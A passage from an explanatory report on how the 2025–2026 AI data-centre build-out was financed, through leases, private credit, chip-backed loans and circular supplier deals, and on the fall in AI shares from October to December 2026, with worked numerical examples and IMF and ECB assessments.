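The ECB also found that free cash flow had turned negative at most hyperscalers in 2026. By Fitzgerald's tally, the four largest still had a combined surplus of $62 billion over twelve months. Both can be true, because one firm's large surplus can outweigh the others' deficits, and many counts of hyperscalers include Oracle.

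In November ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that AI companies might also compete with governments for lenders' money, which could raise borrowing costs for both, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. Several heavily indebted European governments were already paying more for long-term loans.

### Leases and debts outside the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without borrowing the money itself. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a March 2026 note from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to build or buy the site. They put in some of their own money, and the vehicle borrows the rest. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and promises to rent the site or buy its computing capacity for years. The vehicle uses these payments to repay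 its debt.

In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to finance Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. The venture borrowed about $27 billion. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can renew. If it leaves early and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up some of the difference.

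Under American accounting rules, a tenant lists a lease as a liability only once the lease begins, and only for the years the tenant is reasonably certain to stay. A guarantee usually appears at a small value unless the company expects to pay it. Meta can therefore show a far smaller debt than if it had borrowed $27 billion directly. But leaving the site would be hard, because Meta would lose the computing capacity and might owe the guarantee. Three economists call such obligations "shadow borrowing" in a note reported by Insurance Journal (2026). They add that banks often give the financing vehicles credit lines, so a vehicle's financial trouble could hurt a bank that had never lent to the hyperscaler.

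Estimates of these obligations differ about sixfold. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, or 113% of the debt on their balance sheets. The ECB's estimate for mid-2026 was over $4 trillion. Six months of growth cannot explain the difference, so the ECB probably included contracts to buy chips, equipment and electricity, like those behind Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments. These contracts require a company to pay on agreed dates, whether or not its own customers have appeared, but they differ from loans because the company receives goods in return.

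### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Much of the vehicles' debt comes from private credit funds, which collect money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people and lend it directly to companies. These funds held $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. AI companies accounted for over a third of private credit deals in 2025, up from 17% over the previous five years. Valori's *Il credito privato alimenta il boom dell’IA e minaccia la stabilità finanziaria* takes these figures from a May 2026 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries.

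In *The economics of the AI boom*, Bahure sorted about $315 billion of AI borrowing by credit quality. The largest group, $140 billion, had no public rating, while only $25 billion was rated junk, meaning risky debt. An unrated loan may be sound, but outsiders cannot easily tell. The FSB worried that some borrowers used little-known private rating firms to make their debt acceptable to insurers.

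Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, the largest of them, raised $2.3 billion this way in August 2023. The borrower typically puts the chips and the customer's rental contract into a subsidiary, and the customer's payments go to the lenders before anyone else. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips.

How much that protects them depends on how fast the chips lose value. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips, borrows $800 million of the price at 10%, and repays it in five annual instalments of $211 million.

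| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' resale value if it falls 20% a year | If it falls 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $669 million | $800 million | $650 million |
| 2 | $525 million | $640 million | $423 million |
| 3 | $366 million | $512 million | $275 million |
| 4 | $192 million | $410 million | $179 million |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, the lender could sell them at any point and recover the loan. If they lose 35% a year, they are worth less than the loan from the first year to the fourth, and the lender depends on the customer to keep paying. The lender would probably recover even less in a crisis, since many lenders would be selling similar chips at once. In its June 2026 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements also warned that companies often disclose such arrangements poorly and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according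 to Quartz (2026).

### How long a chip lasts in the accounts

The assumed life of a chip also affects the profit its owner reports, because each year the owner deducts part of the chip's price from profit as depreciation. If a company writes off $100 billion of chips evenly over six years, it deducts $16.7 billion a year, compared with $33.3 billion a year over three years. The choice does not change how much cash the company has, because it pays $100 billion for the chips either way.

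If the four hyperscalers put 65% of their combined $730 billion of capex in 2026 into servers and networking, the same share as Alphabet, they would spend about $475 billion on this equipment. That single year's purchases would reduce their combined profit by $79 billion a year if depreciated over six years, or by $158 billion a year if depreciated over three.

An optimistic estimate can also produce a sudden loss. After two years on a six-year schedule, the company still values its $100 billion of chips at $66.7 billion. If it then finds that they will be useful for only one more year, it must charge all $66.7 billion to that year, four times what it had planned.

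Even when a company correctly estimates how long its chips will last, depreciation lags behind spending. A company that buys $100 billion of chips every year and depreciates them evenly over six years records only $16.7 billion of depreciation in the first year, $33.3 billion in the second and $100 billion in the sixth. Profits therefore look best while spending is growing fastest, and depreciation keeps rising for years after spending levels off.

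Companies have disagreed about how many years of useful life to assume for their servers. In early 2025 Amazon cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own from five years to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that the true figure was two or three years and that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

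Rents for older Nvidia chips have so far supported the companies' figures, but Burry's argument is about what happens when newer chips are plentiful.

### A $10 billion circular deal

Some borrowers also get money from their own suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chipmaker's profit margin on them is close to the one Bernstein's figures imply for Nvidia.

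| Step | Chipmaker's accounts | AI developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash −$10 billion; shares in the developer +$10 billion | Cash +$10 billion; shareholders' funds +$10 billion |
| Chip sale | Cash +$10 billion; revenue $10 billion; stock of chips −$2.5 billion; gross profit $7.5 billion | Cash −$10 billion; equipment +$10 billion |

The chipmaker has its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $2.5 billion for shares that it values at $10 billion. The accounts are legal, but the $7.5 billion of profit is real only if the shares are worth the $10 billion that the chipmaker paid for them.

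If the developer rents out its computing capacity for $4 billion a year, spends $1 billion on electricity and staff, and records $2 billion of depreciation, it makes an annual profit of $1 billion. It can then pay for its next chips partly from its own income, and the chipmaker has created a customer that might not otherwise have existed.

If customers pay only $0.5 billion, the developer reports a $2.5 billion loss. Its running costs exceed its income by $0.5 billion, and it has no cash to cover the gap, so it cancels its next order. The chipmaker concludes that its shares in the developer are worth $2 billion and records an $8 billion loss. Over the two years, the chipmaker has lost $0.5 billion, because it spent $2.5 billion making the chips and has $2 billion of shares left.

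The direct loss is small, but the accounts first showed a $7.5 billion profit, and anyone who bought the chipmaker's shares expecting that profit every year loses much more. The loss may also appear in the accounts late, because American rules usually let a company value its stake in a private firm at cost until another share sale sets a new price or there are clear signs of trouble.

Borrowing shifts the loss to the lenders. Suppose the developer adds $20 billion of loans to the $10 billion investment and buys $30 billion of chips. If it then fails and the chips sell for 40% of their price, the lenders recover $12 billion and lose $8 billion. The chipmaker loses its entire $10 billion investment but made $22.5 billion of gross profit on the sale, so it is still $12.5 billion ahead. The chipmaker therefore gains from investing in a customer that can borrow a lot, as long as somebody else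 does the lending.

In the real plan closest to this example, Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The deal was still not final at the end of the year, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. At the full amount, Nvidia would provide $10 billion per gigawatt, about 29% of the $35 billion that Bernstein estimates a one-gigawatt site costs. OpenAI or its partners would have to find the other $25 billion, much of it from lenders. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warned that large supply contracts of this kind encourage banks and private lenders to extend more credit, and make demand look stronger than it is.

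### The IMF's 14 deals

In its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF examined 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment, led by hyperscalers, in financially weaker AI companies. The recipients promised to buy $1.4 trillion of cloud services, computing or chips. The deals also involved about $650 billion of debt, of which about $320 billion was linked to the recipients, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. The $320 billion includes off-balance-sheet borrowing and debt that investors had guaranteed.

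These three sums measure different things, so their total is meaningless. The equity equals about a fifth of the promised purchases, so even if the recipients sent every dollar back to their suppliers, they would still need customers' money, new investment or loans to pay for the other four-fifths. Most of the spending therefore depends on finding customers or lenders later, and is not circular in the narrow sense.

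The IMF's main worry was what it called "wrong-way risk". If an AI developer does badly, a cloud company that owns shares in it and also counts on its orders loses investment value and revenue at the same time. The commitments were also concentrated among a few companies, so one failure could affect several investors.

OpenAI is the clearest case. It had promised about $1.15 trillion to seven suppliers, according to a tally reported by mts.kg, a Kyrgyz website:

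| What OpenAI is buying | Supplier | Commitment ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Oracle | 300 |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft | 250 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services | 38 |
| Cloud computing | CoreWeave | 22 |
| Chips and systems | Broadcom | 350 |
| Chips and systems | Nvidia | 100 |
| Chips and systems | AMD | 90 |

The tally mixes firm contracts with looser agreements that run for many years, so the total is an upper estimate of what OpenAI owes. The Nvidia entry, for instance, is probably the plan that was unfinished at the end of 2025.

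The IMF became more worried during 2026. In January, its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) noted that debt financing was becoming more common. In April, the IMF still described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as "modest currently". By October, it was warning that borrowing and circular deals could amplify a fall in AI share prices.

### Strong hyperscalers, indebted neoclouds

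The IMF report said the hyperscalers themselves have "strong earnings from their core businesses", as quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*. Their free cash flow is falling quickly, but Alphabet could cut its capex and return to generating cash within a few quarters, and its advertising revenue would still cover its interest payments.

CoreWeave has no comparable business to fall back on. It had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026 and planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion that year, while analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *The Global Economy Is Betting Heavily on AI*. The yield on its junk bonds had risen to 16%. Repaying $1 billion over five years costs about $305 million a year at that rate, compared with $264 million at 10%. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $1 million a year.

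CoreWeave's management pointed to $104.2 billion of signed orders, about twice the company's debt. The value of those orders depends on whether customers can pay. Microsoft is very likely to pay, but OpenAI has to raise much of the money it has promised. CoreWeave also needs further loans to build the capacity before it can bill customers for it.

Nvidia has agreed that, until April 2032, it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot otherwise sell. The two companies announced the agreement in September 2025 and valued it at $6.3 billion, about an eighth of CoreWeave's current debt. The agreement reassures lenders, but Nvidia would have to buy the capacity when demand for computing was weak and its own chip sales were falling.

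The research firm Gartner projects that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Some of these may avoid default, because a hyperscaler short of electricity might buy a neocloud for its sites and repay its lenders.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests why companies accept these risks. It models AI as a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue. Each firm spends more to improve its own chances, but much of its gain comes from its rivals, so the industry invests more than the technology justifies. Canals, railways and the internet went through similar booms. In such a race, it can be sensible for a firm to borrow heavily, even if everyone would be better off with less spending.

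### Banks, insurers and funds

Banks' direct exposure looks manageable. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reported that by June 2026 euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, which had not yet used €11 billion of it. The full commitment is less than the cost of one gigawatt-scale data centre. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* reported that the ECB described the region's banks as "well positioned" to absorb shocks. Banks also lend to private credit funds and to the vehicles that own data centres, so their total exposure is higher than these direct commitments.

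Insurers, pension funds and investment funds have more to lose. American technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares held by non-bank investors, according to the ECB's November review. In May the ECB had simulated a severe shock to private credit and found "limited" direct losses at euro area institutions, according to FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds faced larger losses when the simulated shock spread to shares, risky bonds and other loans, so an insurer could lose money even if it held no data-centre loans.

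Investors have borrowed too. "There's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," the IMF's Tobias Adrian said at an ECB conference in the summer of 2026, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. A hedge fund that buys shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further.

Private lenders could also lose if AI succeeds. Business development companies are funds that lend mostly to mid-sized American firms. They have lent about $115 billion to software companies, a fifth of their lending, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026). If AI can do the work of that software, the borrowers may struggle to repay. By July 2026 the loans had shown no sign of this.

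At a meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, FSB members warned that the surge in AI debt could lead to repayment problems and defaults if AI companies' valuations or revenue fell short of expectations, and they made AI a priority for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). The board can recommend action but cannot compel national regulators to take it.

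The IMF modelled a scenario in which disappointing AI profits lead companies to invest less and share prices to fall. By 2028, world GDP would be 0.4% lower, investment 1.3% lower and consumption 0.6% lower. The setback would be comparable to the 0.3-point loss from the war with Iran and far milder than the 2008 crisis, though the IMF added that heavy borrowing could make the shock harsher. Its stress test found that banks would remain broadly resilient to an AI-driven fall in markets combined with higher energy prices and inflation.

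### The case that the borrowing is sound

Defenders of the boom point first to revenue. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48%. AI data centres in 2026 are mostly full, whereas telephone companies laid cable during the internet boom that nobody used for years.

But some of that revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, which is a large customer of Google's cloud. Bret Jensen, an investment writer, estimated that half of the hyperscalers' new infrastructure was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue growth is therefore good evidence that the computing capacity is being used, but weaker evidence that final customers will pay enough for it.

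Long-range forecasts do not settle whether AI revenue will cover the cost of data centres. Gartner expects data centres to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue by 2030, while their owners reportedly need $8.5 trillion to recover their costs and earn a 12% return. The gap is smaller than it looks, because chips bought in 2029 will earn most of their revenue after 2030. Cahn's calculation from 2023 had a similar weakness.

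Supporters also argue that the debt is safe because of who holds it. Slok (2026), chief economist at the private lender Apollo, wrote in a paper for an ECB forum that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are paying for much of the build-out. A pension fund may not need its money for 20 years, about as long as a data centre lasts, whereas bank depositors can withdraw theirs overnight. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* reports that the ECB compared private credit with the American subprime mortgages of 2006. It found that the two markets are similar in dollar terms, but that private credit is about half as large relative to the economy, and its funds borrow little and mostly for long periods.

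Slok's argument applies better to the buildings than to the chips. Computing hardware is most of what a 20-year loan pays for, and it may not last as long as the loan. The ECB made this criticism of hyperscalers' bonds in November. Private credit funds have also faced something like a bank run. By April 2026 Apollo, Blue Owl, Ares, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from some funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The limits kept the funds from having to sell loans quickly, but investors who wanted to withdraw their money had to wait.

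Circular financing has precedents, since suppliers have always helped customers pay. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines finance planes. Such lending is fairly safe when the supplier has many borrowers whose income does not depend on the supplier's success. *The Roundabout*, by scenarica, recounts how it went badly wrong at Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that committed about $8 billion to financing its customers in the late 1990s. Traffic on the new networks grew too slowly, the customers stopped paying, and Lucent had to write off much of the money.

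Like Lucent's deals, the AI deals involve a few large customers that depend on continued funding. But Nvidia and the hyperscalers are far more profitable than Lucent was, and they mostly buy shares instead of making loans. A supplier that holds shares cannot force its customer into default, but it is paid last if the customer fails.

Lenders had become more careful before AI shares fell in the autumn. AI-related debt issuance dropped from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, and banks including JPMorgan were tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had become stressed. A hyperscaler can respond to higher borrowing costs by building more slowly, but a neocloud that needs new loans to finish its data centres may not be able to.

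## October to December 2026: the fall in AI shares

American share prices reached a record on 6 October 2026, a week before the IMF warned that borrowing and circular deals could make a fall worse. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had risen 14% since the start of the year. Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq hit record highs as Treasury yields stall, oil slips* (2026), and analysts expected the index's companies to report profits more than 30% higher than a year before.

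By 20 November the S&P 500 had lost 11.6%, and the Nasdaq composite, which contains a larger share of technology companies, had lost 18%. Both indexes then recovered part of their losses, but AI shares dropped again on 4 December.

### From the record to 4 December

Most of the table's closing figures come from the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026) and the newspaper's reports for 5, 19, 20 and 27 November and 4 December. The figures for 13 November come from WHDH's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week*, and those for 1 December from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

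| Date | Event | S&P 500 | Change since 6 October | Nasdaq | Change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | S&P 500 and Nasdaq both at a record | 7,819 | – | 27,600 | – |
| 5 November | Fear of data-centre bans after the midterm elections | 7,354 | −5.9% | 24,315 | −11.9% |
| 13 November | Day after Nvidia's chief executive resigned | 7,562 | −3.3% | 25,136 | −8.9% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's first day of trading | 7,176 | −8.2% | 23,879 | −13.5% |
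| 20 November | Lowest close in the table | 6,910 | −11.6% | 22,618 | −18.1% |
| 27 November | End of the S&P 500's best week since April 2025 | 7,297 | −6.7% | 24,130 | −12.6% |
| 1 December | AI shares still recovering | 7,404 | −5.3% | 24,800 | −10.1% |
| 4 December | Report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled | 7,297 | −6.7% | 24,187 | −12.4% |

The Nasdaq fell 2.6% on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). On 5 November it fell 5.5%, while the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025. Both indexes rose the following week, even though Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November.

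Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each. The Standard (2026) put the proceeds at $91 billion. Investors had hoped that a successful debut would lift the market. Anthropic's shares rose 17% that day, but the S&P 500 fell for the sixth day in a row. The next day, Anthropic's shares fell more than 8%.

The Nasdaq fell 5.3% on Friday 20 November and 10% over the week. It closed at 25,136.27 on 13 November, 23,879.20 on 19 November and 22,617.73 on 20 November. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) also gives 10% for the week, the worst since March 2020. An early report on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gave the one-day loss of 5.3% as the loss for the week.

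On Monday 23 November, Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, rose nearly 7%, according to an analyst quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Early Sell-Off* (2026). Two days later the Nasdaq composite fell as much as 4.6% in early trading but closed 0.6% lower. It recovered despite new worries about inflation and Trump's plans for more tariffs, reported in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

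On 1 December Nvidia shares were still 34% below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic shares had briefly traded below $83 before climbing to $110.76.

The *Wall Street Journal* interrupted the recovery with a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 8.1% an hour before the close on 4 December. An index of chip companies ended the day down 6.4%, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026).

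### Triggers and underlying causes

The timing of a fall in shares does not always fit the day's news, though market reports usually link the two. On 3 November voters approved dozens of local limits on data centres, and Democrats who wanted stricter rules for AI did well in the midterm elections. But shares had their best day in three months on 4 November, when many results were already public, and fell only on the 5th. Investors may have needed a day to consider what the results meant for construction, or they may have sold for other reasons.

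Huang's resignation mainly hurt Nvidia. Its shares fell 14% at first and ended the day down just over 4%. The S&P 500 lost only 0.4%, while other AI chip shares rose, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/12/2026* (2026). The much larger rise when he returned probably reflected relief after a very bad week as well as confidence in him.

The fall of 20 November had no comparable trigger. NPR attributed it to fears that had been building for weeks, starting with higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve had raised rates in September for the first time in over three years. In early October the US government was paying about 5.65% to borrow for 30 years, close to the highest rate since 2002, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

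Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect years from now. If investors want a return of 9% a year, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $42.24 today. If they want 10%, it is worth $38.55, or 8.7% less. The same change reduces the value of $100 of profit next year by only 0.9%. AI shares are sensitive to rates because much of their value depends on distant profits.

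Rising rates cannot explain the timing, however, because long-term rates also fell after shares peaked. The yield on ten-year government bonds was about 5.28% on the day of the peak. It was 5.16% on 13 November, according to RTTNews' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 Close In The Red But Dow Posts Modest Gain* (2026), about 4.85% on 25 November and about 5.01% on 4 December.

Doubts about AI's profits fit the timing better. In October OpenAI disclosed a projected revenue gap of around $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. The news of 4 December was directly about AI revenue, and AI shares fell sharply while more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

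A few very large companies also made up much of the index, so it fell on 13 November even though more than 60% of its shares rose. An AFP analysis in The Standard found that seven large technology companies had lost over $4 trillion of combined value in about six weeks. On 19 November over 90% of the index's shares fell, so by then investors were selling far more than AI shares.

### How a market fall could spread

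A neocloud that needs $1 billion can raise it by selling 10 million shares at $100 each, but if the price halves it has to sell 20 million. Lenders also become more cautious, because shareholders are less likely to rescue a company in trouble. If the neocloud then postpones a data centre, its suppliers lose orders and their own shares fall.

Circular deals strengthen this loop. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus built for OpenAI (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia might owe the rent just as it was losing one of its largest customers.

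When share prices fall, people who own shares may spend less, which would reduce profits outside the AI industry too. The IMF noted in January that foreigners had been buying more American shares for a decade, so a fall in their price now costs savers abroad more.

By 4 December some of these links had appeared, but the most important ones for the wider economy had not clearly done so:

| Link | Appeared by 4 December? | Evidence |
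|---|---|---|
| Companies raise less by selling shares | Yes, for some | Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion instead of $30 billion or more |
| Credit gets more expensive | Yes, for weaker borrowers | Minevich reported that lenders wanted higher interest and stricter terms |
| Buyers cancel or postpone orders | Not established | Nvidia said its growth plans were intact |
| Suppliers sell less | Not established | Suppliers' shares fell, but American factories expanded in November |
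| Households spend less | Not clearly | Consumer confidence improved, but employment fell slightly |
| Losses spread abroad | Yes, in share prices | South Korea's main index fell 5.2% on 4 December and Japan's fell 2.7% |

Investment in AI companies began to fall well before AI shares peaked. Minevich reports that it dropped from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. The fall in shares cannot have caused this decline, which began months earlier, though a few very large deals can shift these totals.

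CoreWeave's bond yield also reached 16% in October, and Minevich cites Reuters for a nearly 63% chance that the company would default within five years. That figure probably comes from the price of insuring its debt, which was about 10% of the amount insured each year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, this price implies a default risk of about one in six each year, or about 60% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing it.

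A given percentage fall in share prices takes more wealth from households when the stock market is larger relative to the economy. In January the IMF put the value of American shares at 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001. A 6.7% fall from that level destroys wealth worth about 15% of GDP. Economists often assume that people eventually cut yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that assumption, the fall would reduce demand by up to 0.5% of GDP, compared with less than 0.3% for the same percentage fall in 2001. The effect may not show for months. It may also be weaker than this estimate, because foreigners own some of the shares and the S&P 500 was still 6.6% higher on 4 December than at the start of the year.

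Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November; economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. But this was only one month, the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, and job openings in October were the highest since May 2024. The fall in the market may have made employers more cautious, though high interest rates and fuel prices were also discouraging hiring.

### Spending plans since October

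The hyperscalers issued their October forecasts of higher spending before the worst of the fall in AI shares. They usually revise these forecasts with their quarterly results, which are next due in early 2027, so evidence from November and December about their spending plans is mostly indirect.

Much of the evidence suggests that building continued. On 1 December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company's growth plans remained intact despite the new export controls and the change of leadership. She was describing her own company's prospects, however, and customers could still postpone orders. Amazon was raising $13 billion by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The data-centre operator Hut 8 signed a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer, and its shares rose 15%.

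OpenAI's smaller funding round, by contrast, could reduce its spending. It had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but was now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. If each dollar from shareholders would have supported two dollars of borrowing, raising $10 billion less leaves it $30 billion less to spend, which is most of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre by Bernstein's estimate. OpenAI can cover some of the shortfall itself, since it says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

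An OpenAI spokesperson also disputed the pessimistic account of the company's revenue, saying that the annual rate of sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. The *Journal*'s sources said growth had stalled after that quarter ended, so both statements may be correct. OpenAI's reported commitments of about $1.15 trillion equal 23 years of revenue at the November rate. The commitments are spread over many years, but OpenAI can meet them only if its revenue grows several times over or investors keep making up the difference.

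### The IMF's correction scenarios

In October 2026 the IMF estimated what a serious AI correction would cost. In its scenario, disappointing productivity or profits lead companies to cut AI investment sharply. Share prices then fall steeply, loans become harder to get and the effects spread to other countries. By 2028, world GDP would be 1.1% lower than in the main forecast and American GDP 1.8% lower. In today's economy, those losses would be about $1.4 trillion a year worldwide, including nearly $600 billion in the United States.

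The IMF had published a milder scenario in October 2025 and cited it again in January 2026. In that scenario, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter financial conditions would reduce world growth by 0.4% relative to the forecast. In January the IMF also described a worse case, with weaker productivity gains and a larger fall in shares, that would concentrate losses in the United States and Asia.

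The IMF's older figure of 0.4% is a reduction in growth, while its newer figure of 1.1% is the total gap in the level of GDP by 2028. If that gap opened evenly over 2027 and 2028, growth would be about 0.55 points lower each year. The increase in the IMF's estimate is therefore smaller than it looks. The 0.4% loss by 2028 in the IMF's October 2026 modelling, described above with the banks' stress test, is also a gap in the level of GDP, but that modelling probably assumes a smaller shock.

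One reason for a higher estimate is that AI had become a larger part of the financial system. According to the IMF's October report, as quoted in The Irish Times, AI-linked shares and credit "now account for a large share of both markets".

The IMF's Petya Koeva Brooks thought even this fall in output was unlikely to cause a global recession. The IMF's main forecast is for 3.4% growth in 2027, so losing 0.55 points would leave growth near 2.9%. A longer war is a separate risk. The IMF estimated that oil above $130 a barrel through the first quarter of 2027 would take another half-point off that year's growth. If the two effects added up, global growth would be about 2.4%, the weakest since 2020.

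The scenario begins with a sharp cut in AI investment, so the autumn market fall does not yet match it. But investors can sell shares because they expect such a cut, and their selling can help cause one by making it harder for companies to raise money.

Central banks may also be less able to help. In January the IMF said that a rapid fall in demand would call for quick interest rate cuts. But American inflation was still high, and in early December traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week. The weak jobs report only reduced the small chance of an unusually large rise.

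### What earlier busts left behind

British railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Parliament had approved about 9,500 miles of new line during the boom, and companies abandoned about a third of it. They still built more than 6,000 miles, over half the length of Britain's present network. Most shareholders did badly, but passengers and factories used the railways for generations.

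The telecommunications bust began in 2000, after companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. The new owners could profit at prices that would have ruined the old ones, and cheap capacity helped later internet companies grow.

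Fibre could lie unused until demand arrived and still be useful, because a cable costs little to keep, lasts for decades and can carry more traffic when its owner replaces the equipment at each end. An accelerator with a useful life of five years loses a fifth of that life each year it stands idle, so it would probably no longer be useful if demand arrived six years late.

An AI bust would leave usable infrastructure behind. At Bernstein's prices, about $15 billion of a $35 billion site goes to physical infrastructure, much of which lasts 20 years or more. Alphabet and Microsoft spend a smaller share on long-lived assets. A buyer could install newer chips in a bankrupt company's building and, where power is scarce, might pay well for its grid connection.

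Because chips have short lives, a surplus after a bust does not last long. Fibre owners, by contrast, had to wait for traffic to catch up with their cables. If companies stopped buying accelerators that last five years, they would lose about a fifth of their capacity each year, and a shortage could return within a few years if demand kept growing. But suppliers and lenders would have to survive until then, and the original investors would still have lost their money.

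### Repricing or bust?

Investors who see the fall as a repricing think AI shares had become too expensive and are now reasonably priced. On 1 December, BlackRock's research arm advised clients to hold more American shares because it saw the fall as a buying opportunity. At the time, the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times its companies' expected yearly profits, the lowest multiple since 2023.

Many of the losses also followed very large gains. According to Fakti.bg's account of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, chip shares doubled and then fell 43%, which left them 14% higher than before. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then fell 53%, so they were still up by almost 90%. The *Journal*'s James Mackintosh called this the bursting of a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers, and thought it was too early to say whether a larger AI bubble was also bursting.

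However, the 17-times multiple is only as reliable as the profit forecasts behind it, and these depend partly on AI spending. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 billion of chips that cost $25 billion to make. It reports $75 billion of gross profit at once. The buyers spread the $100 billion cost over six years, so they deduct only $16.7 billion in the first year. Before the chips have earned anything, combined profits are $58 billion higher. If the buyers order nothing the next year, Nvidia's $75 billion disappears but the buyers still deduct $16.7 billion. A cut in AI spending would therefore reduce the profit forecasts that make shares look cheap.

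The size of the fall so far is a poor guide to how it will end. The S&P 500 finished 2000 nearly 15% below its peak, a slightly larger fall than it had suffered by 20 November 2026. By October 2002 it was 49% below its peak, and the Nasdaq was down 78%. Shares also rallied strongly at times during that decline, so the recovery of late November is weak evidence that they had reached their lowest point.

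The fall looks like a repricing for the hyperscalers, which have large profits from other work and could still borrow. But conditions already resemble a bust for neoclouds that need new loans at 16% to finish their data centres. Minevich expects many distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031, mostly among developers without cheap power or reliable customers. The hyperscalers could limit the distress by renting or buying the sites, or worsen it by cutting their own spending in the same period.

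## 2018 to 2026: whether the spending brings advanced AI sooner

Investors who sold AI shares in the autumn of 2026 doubted that the spending would bring in enough revenue. The spending could bring better AI sooner even if they were right, because a data centre that loses money can still speed up research. That depends on how much working hardware the money buys, how much of that hardware goes to research, and how much the extra hardware helps researchers.

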